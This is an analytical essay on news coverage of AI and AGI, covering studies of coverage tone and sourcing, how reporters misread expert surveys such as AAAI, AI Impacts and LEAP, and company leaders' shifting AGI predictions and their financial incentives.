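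An article's tone also varied with the kind of person it quoted. Of the articles that quoted people working in business, 51% were mainly positive, compared with 43% of those that quoted researchers outside companies and only 14% of those that quoted politicians or officials. The figure for researchers is surprisingly high, partly because many of them were describing their own inventions. Former company employees appeared in 32 articles, more than half of which were mainly negative. They included Timnit Gebru, who had lost her job as co-leader of Google's ethical AI team in a dispute with the company. Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo would now count as former employees too. Activists appeared in just eight of the 208 articles.

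### Do the sources cause the tone?

The gap between 71% and 12% is large, but it doesn't show that quoting a company makes a reporter write more kindly about AI. The event behind the story may determine both who is quoted and how positive the article is. If a start-up launches a tool that reads X-rays, the reporter calls the founder and writes about what the tool can do. If police arrest the wrong man because of face-recognition software, the reporter calls a lawyer and a civil-liberties group, and a quotation from the software's maker would hardly make the article positive. A reporter may also settle on an argument first and then look for people who agree with it.

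The comparison also depends on which articles fell into each group. The 41 articles without invested sources include some that quoted nobody. One of the researchers' examples of disappointed coverage is an essay in the Post that Gebru co-wrote, and essayists often argue a case without quoting anyone. The Journal, whose coverage was more favorable to AI, supplied nearly half the sample, so differences between newspapers could explain some of the apparent effect of sources.

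Reporters could also disagree with the people they quoted. Among the 52 articles with only invested sources, 38% of those in the Times were still mainly critical, compared with 7% of those in the Journal. Vicsek and colleagues read the critical articles closely and found that the journalists had supplied the criticism themselves. The percentages are based on small numbers, since only 11 of the 52 articles were mainly critical.

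The correlation is still useful to readers, who can check for themselves whether an article quotes only the makers of a product. Such an article is much more likely to be favourable, whatever the reason. Readers would need to be more careful with AGI forecasts, because Vicsek and colleagues mostly studied stories about particular products, whose makers want people to think well of them. The head of an AI company who forecasts AGI may also warn that it could be catastrophic, as Dario Amodei has. The study's coders would put much of what he says under costs, although he has as large a stake in the technology as anyone.

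### More disappointment than hype

Vicsek and colleagues count coverage as hype only when its language is grandiose, with talk of revolutions and breakthroughs, and media attention is rising. On most comparisons, attention was not rising in the year they studied. The three newspapers' coverage of AI had peaked in 2019 and then declined, although there was still far more of it than in the early 2010s.

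The language was mostly restrained too. Few articles made grandiose promises, and those that did often limited them to a sentence or two linked to someone invested in the product. For example, a Journal report about Amazon's voice assistant included the claim that we live in "the golden era of AI". Kevin Roose's Times review of a book about AI provided examples of both hype (AI "will change the world") and criticism (current systems could be "clunky and erratic at times").

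Disappointment was more common, and it was sometimes the subject of a whole article. In July 2021 the Times looked back at Watson, the IBM system that was supposed to transform medicine and business, and called it a sobering example of "hype and hubris around A.I." Despite its positive coverage, the Journal ran an article headlined "Why Artificial Intelligence Isn't Intelligent". Some journalists welcomed AI's slow progress because it meant that people would keep their jobs. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned fear of mass unemployment, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

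AGI was almost absent from the sample, and the articles that mentioned it or superintelligence usually criticised the idea as unrealistic or as a source of hype. Nine articles in ten were mainly about the present, but 41% compared AI now with AI later, and most of those comparisons were hopeful. Articles with only invested sources, such as people building AI, were almost four times as likely to describe a brighter future as articles with only non-invested ones.

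Vicsek and colleagues argue that writing only about the present is also a kind of forecast. If newspapers keep describing what AI fails to do and seldom report what researchers expect next, readers may assume that little will change. The study didn't test this on readers, but the worry is reasonable. On 29 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, the Journal reported that, according to researchers, it was "now time to reset expectations" of AI.

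### How separate stories add up to a general AI

Newspapers can lead readers to expect very general AI without using the term AGI. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2022), in *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, closely analysed the language of British news coverage and found that outlets shape what readers expect of AI through the sources they choose and the comparisons they offer.

The choice of source can shape readers' expectations, since a founder and a sceptical professor will describe different futures. Reporters can also shape them through comparisons, without quoting anyone. A reporter who compares AI to electricity implies that it will spread everywhere and mostly improve life. Readers will expect governments to step in if the comparison is with nuclear weapons, and investors to lose money if it is with the dot-com bubble. Vicsek and colleagues counted comparisons with electricity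 and fire among their signs of hype. The Times article on Watson lowered expectations by comparing what IBM had promised with what it had delivered.

Brennen and colleagues say that British outlets used these techniques to build up a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", meaning a collection of technologies that together can solve almost any problem. It is "pseudo" because no single machine in the coverage has this ability. One article might say that AI can detect tumours, another that it can balance an electricity grid, and a third that it can deliver coffee. Because every headline calls these systems "AI", a regular reader could come to think of them as one technology that can do all three, even though they may have nothing in common except the label.

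Unlike an AGI forecast, this expectation can form without anyone stating it. It has no date or author, so a sceptic has nothing to rebut. It also complicates the finding that AGI was almost absent from American papers, because counting the term would miss an idea that readers put together from many articles. But more than half the articles in the American sample mentioned AI's shortcomings, which should have made the idea harder to sustain there.

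### What changed after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, such as the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. They excluded newspapers that require a subscription, including the Times and the Post. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it.

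The researchers used software to label "semantic frames" in sentences that mentioned AI. A semantic frame is a simple situation that a word brings to mind, with roles for those involved, and is different from a frame in media research. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, "warning" brings to mind a situation in which the artists are the speakers and the images are the topic. The software labelled about 420,000 such situations, and the researchers compared how common each type was before and after the release.

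Coverage after ChatGPT reported people's statements more often, with more words for saying and reporting. Words for leaders, such as "CEO" and "president", rose from 0.6% to 1.1% of all labels, and the share of labels for warnings tripled. The proportion of articles with at least one label related to danger, such as risk, attack or deception, rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% afterwards.

A sentence labelled as being about danger might describe AI catching criminals, so two of the researchers read 400 of these sentences, half from each period, to judge whether AI was the source of the danger. One judged that it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about practical problems such as fraud. Sentences about vague or unspecified threats roughly doubled.

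The share of AI articles that mentioned AGI stayed at about 1.9%, but the number rose from 15 to 100 because there was so much more coverage of AI. People who read the news in general were therefore much more likely to come across AGI. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused all these changes. Image generators had also become popular in the summer of 2022, and they shaped much of the earlier coverage.

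Their software could detect that leaders came up more often, but the researchers did not count who was quoted. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) counted the people quoted in a sample of Times articles from January to March 2024. Of these, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry, about twice the industry's share in the 2018 British study, although the samples are too different to compare directly. Civil-society organisations supplied only 3.5% of the people mentioned.

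Barakat also noticed that the Times called people from technology companies "AI experts" but called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley an "outside expert". Academics and campaigners tended to appear as sceptics, whatever they had said. In stories about AGI forecasts, such labels could make a company's predicted date sound like the expert view and a professor's sound like an objection. Barakat works for a public-interest firm that wants journalists to quote a wider range of people, and she does not say how many articles she read, so her percentages are less reliable than those of the larger studies.

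American coverage was relatively cautious despite its high share of industry sources. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to extract the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from January 2022 to September 2024. The articles came from English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories more often had cautionary morals about risk, greed and bias, while stories elsewhere emphasized progress and cooperation more.

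Piper and Pearman then asked whether North American journalists were unusually worried about AI or simply negative about everything. They compared the AI articles with 4,000 others from the same outlets. In North America, AI coverage was less negative than other coverage, with about 33% of AI articles negative compared with about 41% of the others. In the other regions, negative articles made up less than 15% of AI coverage and less than 25% of other coverage. North American articles drew cautionary morals more often than articles from other regions, but the gap shrank from 15 percentage points to 5 once the researchers allowed for how negative each article was.

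The two language models often chose different keywords for the same story, so the details are uncertain. The comparison with other news is still valuable because most studies of AI coverage don't include one. A researcher who finds that 43% of the Times's AI articles focus mainly on costs can't tell whether that share is high without knowing how the Times covers other subjects, such as banks or schools.

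Other recent work also finds that coverage is mixed. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found that the papers were fascinated with ChatGPT but took a more critical approach than earlier researchers had assumed. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (2026), which covers 18,032 articles, reports that descriptions of AI as having a human-like mind were not dominant and varied more by outlet than by region. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that the Times and the Journal wrote most often about generative AI's effects on society and the economy.

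Research of this kind comes out well after the coverage it describes. The JRC (2025), the European Commission's research centre, counted 293,729 articles about generative AI in mainstream European online media, but its data stop in July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's president said AGI had arrived.

### Does the press inflate AI or deflate it?

Rasmus Nielsen, who co-wrote the British studies and was then director of the Reuters Institute, argues in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that journalists help build up hype about AI. He says that industry sources lead the coverage and that reporters often take claims about AI at face value, including claims about what it will do in future. He cites his own team's counts, a Canadian study that found technology news optimistic, with few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive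 and business-minded coverage.

Vicsek and colleagues found that expectations were being lowered. Nielsen reports a third complaint, from people in the technology industry, that the press is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls this "AI panic" and says that journalists emphasize possible human extinction at the expense of present harms such as discrimination.

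Much of the dispute is about the meaning of "hype". Suppose a newspaper reports, in plain language and quoting only the company, that a company's new software cuts the time doctors need to read a scan by 40% and will be in most hospitals within five years. Nielsen could fairly call this hype, because the newspaper has passed on a sales forecast without checking it. Vicsek's coders would probably record a benefit and a source with a stake in the product, but no hype, because nobody used grand language. Both teams found that business people are among the most common sources, and that articles quoting them tend to be positive.

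The definitions also differ on warnings. Vicsek and colleagues would class an article saying AGI could wipe out humanity by 2030 as mainly about costs, and would not count its language as hype, because they reserved that word for positive expectations. Yet such an article still credits AI with enormous power within a few years. The researchers mention that some scholars call this "doomsday hype", and suggest that later studies include it. Until then, a finding of "little hype" is weak evidence of how newspapers treat alarming AGI forecasts.

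Timing explains some of the remaining differences between the studies. The British team collected its articles in 2018, when attention to AI was rising. Vicsek and colleagues chose 2021, when attention had fallen and several expensive projects had disappointed their backers. Nielsen notes that most of the research he cites predates the surge in coverage of generative AI. A technology's reputation can change quickly, so coverage from 2018 or 2021 is a poor guide to what newspapers are writing in 2026.

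Outlets matter at least as much. In the same year, the Journal was twice as likely as the Post to publish a mainly positive article about AI. Whether a study found the press enthusiastic or worried would therefore depend on whether it drew mostly on business papers or on the Post. Individual reporters can also make a difference, so some of what looks like a newspaper's attitude to AI may be that of the few people who cover it. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an analysis of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years, of which Metz alone wrote more than 200.

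The evidence supports Nielsen on who gets quoted, since industry sources are prominent in every period researchers have examined. It doesn't support the broader idea that the press as a whole exaggerates AI's future. Elite American papers mostly avoided the subject before ChatGPT's release, and coverage on the free news sites became more fearful afterward.

These researchers all measured tone or sources, which don't show whether the coverage was accurate. A sober article can turn out to be less accurate than an excited one. The Times was right about Watson in 2021, and that year's AI systems were clunky. But in 2021 and 2022 the three papers relayed advice to expect less of AI, shortly before some of the fastest progress in the field's history.

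## How far apart are experts when they are asked systematically?

Reporters make a claim about experts as a group when they write that "most experts" doubt AGI will come soon, or that "experts say" it may come next year. Surveys can test such claims. Researchers have put the same questions to hundreds or thousands of AI specialists, including many whom newspapers never quote. But the surveys differ in whom they asked, what they asked and when, so a journalist can find one to support almost any story.

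Four surveys matter most here. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) includes the survey that Cade Metz cited in the Times. In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published AI papers, as part of a series run by the research group AI Impacts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about hopes and fears instead of dates.

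| Survey | Whom they asked | Answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, published March 2025 | The society's community, two-thirds of them academics | 475 to the survey as a whole | Will "scaling up current AI approaches" produce AGI? | 76%: unlikely or very unlikely |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | 1,714 | When could machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
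| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | The same | 774 | When could they do every occupation? | 10% chance by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | Computer scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists | Panel of over 300 experts | What share of the panel will say in 2030 that "rapid progress" fits best? | 23% on average |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | The same panel | Panel of over 300 experts | If most of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, when will that be? | Median 2050 |
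| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers posted online | 3,718 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3%: existential risk |

### A question about method, reported as a date

The AAAI question was whether more of what companies are already doing will produce AGI. It gave no date, so the answers don't show when respondents expect AGI. A researcher who thinks today's methods will fail, but expects better ones to produce AGI within five years, would be among the sceptical 76%. A researcher who thinks today's methods will work, but only after decades of building data centres, would not be, despite expecting AGI much later.

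Metz nevertheless used the result in an article about timing. The survey offers no evidence for his further claim that a new idea would take years to develop. Other reporters also changed the question. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* made it about language models, although respondents were judging "current AI approaches" in general. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* went further, since a method that is insufficient on its own can still be the right path if something is added to it.

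"Unlikely" can also cover a wide range of probabilities. In one question in their own survey, Grace and colleagues defined it for respondents as a 10–40% chance. The AAAI respondents may have used the word differently, but someone who chose it could easily have thought there was a one-in-four chance that scaling alone would be enough.

The 76% may be based on answers from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose the questions on reasoning, and 31% chose those on robots and other AI with a body. AAAI warned readers about self-selection in the answers on robots and other AI with a body. The same caution applies to the AGI questions, which people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. About a fifth of all respondents were students.

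The answers on reasoning help explain the scepticism. Of the respondents who chose that topic, 62% thought that symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons as well as a human. Many respondents evidently doubted that neural networks could reason that well on their own. Reporters could have covered this technical view without turning it into a forecast.

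O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. This is consistent with the AAAI figure, because someone can believe both that AGI will certainly come and that today's methods won't produce it. "Inevitable" doesn't specify a date, and the researchers did not define AGI, so respondents may have been agreeing to different things.

### One curve, two headlines

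The AI Impacts survey did ask for dates. When its results came in, in October 2023, an editor could have run either of these headlines:

- "Machines could outdo humans at everything within four years, say AI researchers"
- "Human-level machines are a generation away, say AI researchers"

The first uses 2027, the year the combined forecast reaches a 10% probability, and the second uses 2047, the year it reaches 50%. Giving both years with their probabilities in one sentence would have kept readers from being misled by either.

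Even that sentence would omit how much individual forecasts differ, because the 10% is an average. The average is 10% if ten researchers each see a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027, but also if nine of them give a 2% chance and the tenth gives 82%. The same figure can therefore describe a group in which everyone regards HLMI by 2027 as a serious outside possibility, or one in which nearly everyone dismisses it and one person expects it. Grace and colleagues published a random selection of individual forecasts along with the average, and these vary very widely, so "AI researchers think there is a 10% chance" describes the community better than it describes most of its members.

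The 50% year fell by 13 years, from 2060 in the summer 2022 survey to 2047 in the autumn 2023 survey. Over the previous six years it had moved by just one. ChatGPT and several stronger models came out between the last two surveys. Grace and colleagues also widened the survey from two conferences to six conferences and journals, but respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions, so the wider sample does not explain the shift.

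Forecasts for particular abilities moved much less. Of the 32 specific tasks included in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, 21 were expected sooner than before and 11 later, and the average date moved only one year earlier. This is odd given that the date for AI to do everything came forward by 13 years. Respondents may have decided that the hardest tasks, which were not on the list, would follow the easier ones more quickly. Or answers to the broad question may depend more on the mood of the field. It is impossible to tell from the survey which explanation is right, but the second would be a good reason not to base a news story on a single year's jump.

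### Why occupations take 69 years longer than tasks

The same survey could have produced a third headline, "AI won't be able to do every job until next century". Its 2116 date for full automation, when machines can do every occupation, is hard to reconcile with its 2047 date for HLMI, when they can do every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI, and it might come earlier.

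The researchers assigned the two questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions themselves rather than from one group being more sceptical than the other. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

Before reaching the main question, the occupations group estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and give a date for it. Someone who has just answered 2100 for kindergarten teachers can hardly say that all occupations will be automatable by 2047. The tasks group never had to think of a hardest case. They were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, an instruction the occupations group did not receive, but this alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of several decades.

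It is unclear which group gave the better forecast. Thinking about hard cases may have corrected an oversight, or it may have focused people on an extreme example. A third result from the survey supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human level since they began working in it, and projected that pace forward. The middle projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. But this calculation assumes that progress continues at a steady pace and the final part is no harder than the rest.

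Even careful readers can explain the answers in a way that is inconsistent with the questions. The survey asked about the feasibility of full automation of labour, not its adoption, and the definition required only that the machines could be built. Yet Sarma and colleagues wrote that full automation comes later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability.

A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents were asked in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a given advance, and the other half were asked how likely it was within 10, 20 or 50 years. For HLMI, the first wording gave a 50% chance within 17 years and the second within 34, which in 2023 meant roughly 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Using only one wording would have made it seven years earlier or ten years later, with the same population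 and the same definition.

### The "average expert" and the 23%

In November 2025, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compared company leaders' predictions with LEAP's first results. It reported that experts gave the leaders' timeline of rapid progress "only a 23% chance of actually happening".

LEAP described three possible levels of progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days, outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. LEAP asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was.

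A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Two panellists could both predict that 23% of votes will go to "rapid" for different reasons. One may be sure that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of colleagues to wrongly choose "rapid". The other may see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that no one will.

Asking for the "best match" causes a separate problem, because panellists in 2030 might choose the rapid scenario as the closest of the three even if AI has cured no cancers. The survey also had no option below "slow", which critics thought already required a lot of progress. A defender of the survey replied that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the nearest match. That is true, but support for "slow" then includes people who expect much less than it describes.

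Gizmodo repeated an error made by the institute, which had presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. After critics pointed out both problems online, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the forecasters who answered the question had misdescribed it in the same way, so a reporter on deadline could hardly have been expected to notice the mistake.

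Gizmodo added its own mistake by treating the scenario as roughly what Silicon Valley means by superintelligence. It had described superintelligence, or AGI, as AI that could beat humans on all fronts, and the scenario covers only some of them. It also compared the figure with leaders' statements about different things, Sam Altman's about AGI and Elon Musk's about an AI smarter than all humans combined. The headline turned the 23% into a "no", but if it had really been a probability, a nearly one-in-four chance of such a world within about five years would have been remarkable news.

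Murphy and colleagues did find that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. For example, the median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, while Dario Amodei had warned of overall unemployment of 10–20% within one to five years. Gizmodo could have based its headline on answers like this one.

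### The panel's dates for AGI

In LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel answered a direct question about AGI. The survey used the definition given earlier, under which AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all desk work at a limited cost. In the results, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. All three dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists.

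Allowing for the median expert's 80% chance that this happens lowers the figures to about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and puts even odds at around 2057. These figures are rough because the expert who gave the median probability may not have given the median year. A footnote in the institute's summary describes AGI as AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work. That is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so a journalist who used the footnote's definition would be describing a different milestone.

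This question is also about what panellists will agree on, but the answer is the probability that a majority will agree, which avoids the confusion over vote shares. Experts may still recognise AGI only some time after it arrives. People who think it arrived with the first large language models would say that recognition is already late.

In autumn 2023, Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on Artificial General Intelligence* put a similar question to a broader group, asking 231 experts and analysts whether scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. They split almost evenly, with 49% calling it unlikely and 45% likely. A reporter could have written either "Nearly half of experts expect AGI by 2040" or "Experts lean against AGI by 2040". LEAP's much lower figure for roughly the same date does not show that experts became more sceptical, because LEAP used a stricter definition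 and asked different people, and "likely" in the earlier survey could mean anything above even odds.

On one of the 2026 panel's shorter-term questions, AI progress nearly matched the year-end forecasts before the survey had closed. METR measures how long software tasks would take a skilled person, and reports the longest tasks that an AI model completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the record for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed 3.1 hours.

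Events also moved faster than the panel's first report suggested. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. Anthropic's November 2026 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The forecast didn't rule this out, but few people who give those odds for a 15-year period expect the event in the first year. Forecasts in an older study by the institute were also too late. According to Gizmodo, experts in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but a Google system did it in July 2025.

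These misses all concern mathematics and software, where AI has advanced fastest, so they don't show that 2050 is wrong for every desk job. They are a reason to give a survey's date alongside its result. Panellists do revise their views, but slowly. Among those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, estimates of AI's importance by 2040 rose by 0.2 points for experts and 0.4 for superforecasters, on a ten-point scale of technological impact. The second round came before the mathematical results of the autumn.

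### Why 3% and 51% can both be right

In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance of advanced AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Either figure would appeal to headline writers, though the first suggests that the profession is frightened and the second that it is calm.

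The questions measure different things. A researcher can believe that AI has a 10% chance of eventually ending humanity, still worry most about the fraud and fake videos that already exist, and so may well write "deepfakes" when asked for "one thing". The two surveys agree more than the headline figures suggest. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, false information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and misinformation was among the three most common worries in the later survey.

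The 3% also depends on how the survey team sorted the answers into 51 categories. The largest category, malicious use, contained only 10.6% of responses. Existential risk had 3.4%, alignment and control 4.0%, advanced AI 2.0%, unspecified safety fears 1.6% and human disempowerment 1.0%. Together these last five come to at most 12%, and probably less, because the team put some answers in more than one category. If the team had combined them, it could have reported that about one in ten of the researchers surveyed worried most about powerful AI escaping human control. That would still be a small minority, and the various kinds of misuse, combined in the same way, came to nearly 25%.

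O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking respondents to put a probability on extinction, which they think hides the diversity of researchers' views and treats them as if they had special access to the future. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. That is a fair warning, but their own team began from scepticism about long-term, speculative risks. An open question about worries also cannot show how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, so anyone who wants to know that has to ask for a probability.

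The paper is from March 2026, but its respondents answered in June and July 2024. The researchers invited 99,516 authors. Their response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who began the survey, while the final analysis included 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. The survey asked in 2024 for each respondent's single greatest worry, and few of those invited replied, so "Only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction" would be a poor summary.

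### How much of the disagreement is real?

The randomised questions give the cleanest evidence because only the wording varies. Changing "tasks" to "occupations", along with the questions that came before, moved the 50% point by 69 years. Asking for probabilities instead of years moved it by 17 years. These differences come from how the question was asked, not from disagreement between people. They suggest that many researchers don't have a settled date in mind and work one out when asked, which makes their answers easy to influence.

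The effect of definitions is harder to isolate, because surveys that define AGI differently usually differ in other ways too. Some forecasts don't define it at all. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ended its latest list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining the term. LEAP's median is 23 years later, but nobody can say how much of that gap is disagreement about the technology.

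Experts' forecasts seem to differ less by profession than newspaper readers might expect, given that reporters often present economists as sceptics and industry people as enthusiasts. In LEAP's first three surveys, the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists with one another on every suitable question. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not much more than the 20 or so expected by chance. However, only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the results provide little evidence about whether people inside the leading companies see things differently.

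The differences are larger between people who publish AI research and people who regularly forecast AGI. Grace and colleagues note that the median on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, and the AI Futures Project gives even earlier dates. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to forecast it, which may skew these estimates toward earlier dates. Academic researchers may lean toward later dates. AAAI describes a community that learned to avoid speculating about the future after promising too much and going through several slumps. Among researchers, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America in all three AI Impacts surveys.

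The phrase "experts say" doesn't show how far apart experts are. Croxton's November 2026 headline, that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, requires only a few experts who consider it possible, while the claim that "the average expert disagrees" requires a survey. Both could have been accurate on the same day, and they were published a year apart, during which the evidence changed a great deal. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, compared five kinds of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, but concluded that none of their forecasts looked especially reliable. Todd later scored past forecasts and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, which gives some reason to think the timelines in older surveys are too long.

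Experts still disagree widely when they answer the same question at the same time. On the Millennium Prize question, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave a chance of 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. These answers can't all be equally good, and changing the definition of AGI wouldn't reconcile them.

But Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts made up only about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. Suppose one expert's forecast for AGI centres on 2035 and another's on 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, meaning roughly that neither would be surprised to be wrong by a decade in either direction. Each forecast is also centred 10 years from the midpoint, 2045, so disagreement and uncertainty contribute equally, and the combined forecast has a standard deviation of about 14 years. If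 the two experts talked until they agreed on 2045 but became no surer of it, the standard deviation would fall only to 10 years. An article that quotes one saying 2035 and the other saying 2055 shows that they disagree, but readers also need to know that each thinks the other could be right.

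## Do company leaders know more than the sceptics, or are they selling something?

Newspaper readers are more likely to have heard Sam Altman's view of AGI than the median forecast of any survey. Murphy and colleagues found that most expert forecasts fall well short of company leaders' warnings. Sceptics attribute the difference to the leaders' need for investors to believe that AGI is near. Defenders say the leaders know more because they have seen models that nobody outside their companies has used. Both explanations can be true of the same person. This leaves readers unsure whether to trust an executive's date more or less than a professor's, though past forecasts give some idea.

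### What the executives predicted

At the start of 2025 the heads of the main AI companies broadly agreed. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, links their confidence to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. When Google DeepMind called AGI "plausible" by 2030, Fortune (2025) described this as a slightly longer timeline than those of its rivals. A year later the dates had scattered. "Now the consensus is gone," Matteo Wong wrote in February 2026 in The Atlantic's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*

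The table below also draws on AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that logs and grades prominent predictions, and on 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, which reports on a podcast interview with Altman.

| Who | When | Forecast | Milestone | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | By the end of 2025 | AI smarter than any human | AI Forecast Ledger |
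| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | No date, but "confident we know how to build" it | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | Fortune |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2025 | Probably in three to five years | AGI | Wiblin |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | By April 2025 | In "two to three years" | AI that surpasses people "in almost everything" | Fortune |
| Musk and Amodei | By February 2026 | Possibly by the end of 2026 | AGI, which Amodei prefers to call powerful AI | The Atlantic |
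| Hassabis | By February 2026 | Perhaps another decade | AGI | The Atlantic |
| Altman | By February 2026 | Already past: it "kind of went whooshing by" | AGI | The Atlantic |
| Altman | July 2026 | Very close | AGI | 龙 |

Altman's two statements from 2026 are hard to reconcile. He first said that AGI had already gone by, then said some months later that it was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. In September his colleague Greg Brockman told reporters "I think it might be about this model", meaning GPT-6 Astra, but left users to decide whether it was AGI, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026).

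A different problem with Amodei's forecast is that its date seems to keep moving. A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030*, a version of Todd's March 2025 article, noticed that Amodei had predicted on a podcast in 2023 that something much like AGI would arrive within two to three years, and was still saying two to three years 20 months later. The commenter compared this to Musk's promises about self-driving cars. The comparison is a little unfair, because the milestones were different. In 2023 Amodei was talking about a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, which is much easier than surpassing people in almost everything. But news stories rarely have room for that distinction, and someone who remembered only "two to three years" would reasonably conclude that the date had slipped.

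### What an early date is worth

AI companies pay for data centres long before the models they train there earn anything, so they need investors and suppliers who believe in the payoff. The payoff's date matters as well as its size. An investor who wants a return of 20% a year would pay about $58 today for $100 in three years, but less than $3 for $100 in twenty years. If most of a company's value lies in AGI, an executive who persuades investors that AGI is three years away rather than twenty makes the company look about twenty times as valuable.

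Altman has said that when OpenAI first asked cloud providers, chipmakers and energy suppliers for computing power on the scale it wanted, almost all of them answered that it was completely crazy, as 龙 recounts. Microsoft was the first to agree. Altman also said that in early 2025 OpenAI worried whether its revenue would grow fast enough to pay for all the computing power it was buying. He announced in the same period that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. He may have been entirely sincere, since OpenAI could doubt its revenue without doubting AGI, but the company badly needed other people to share his confidence.

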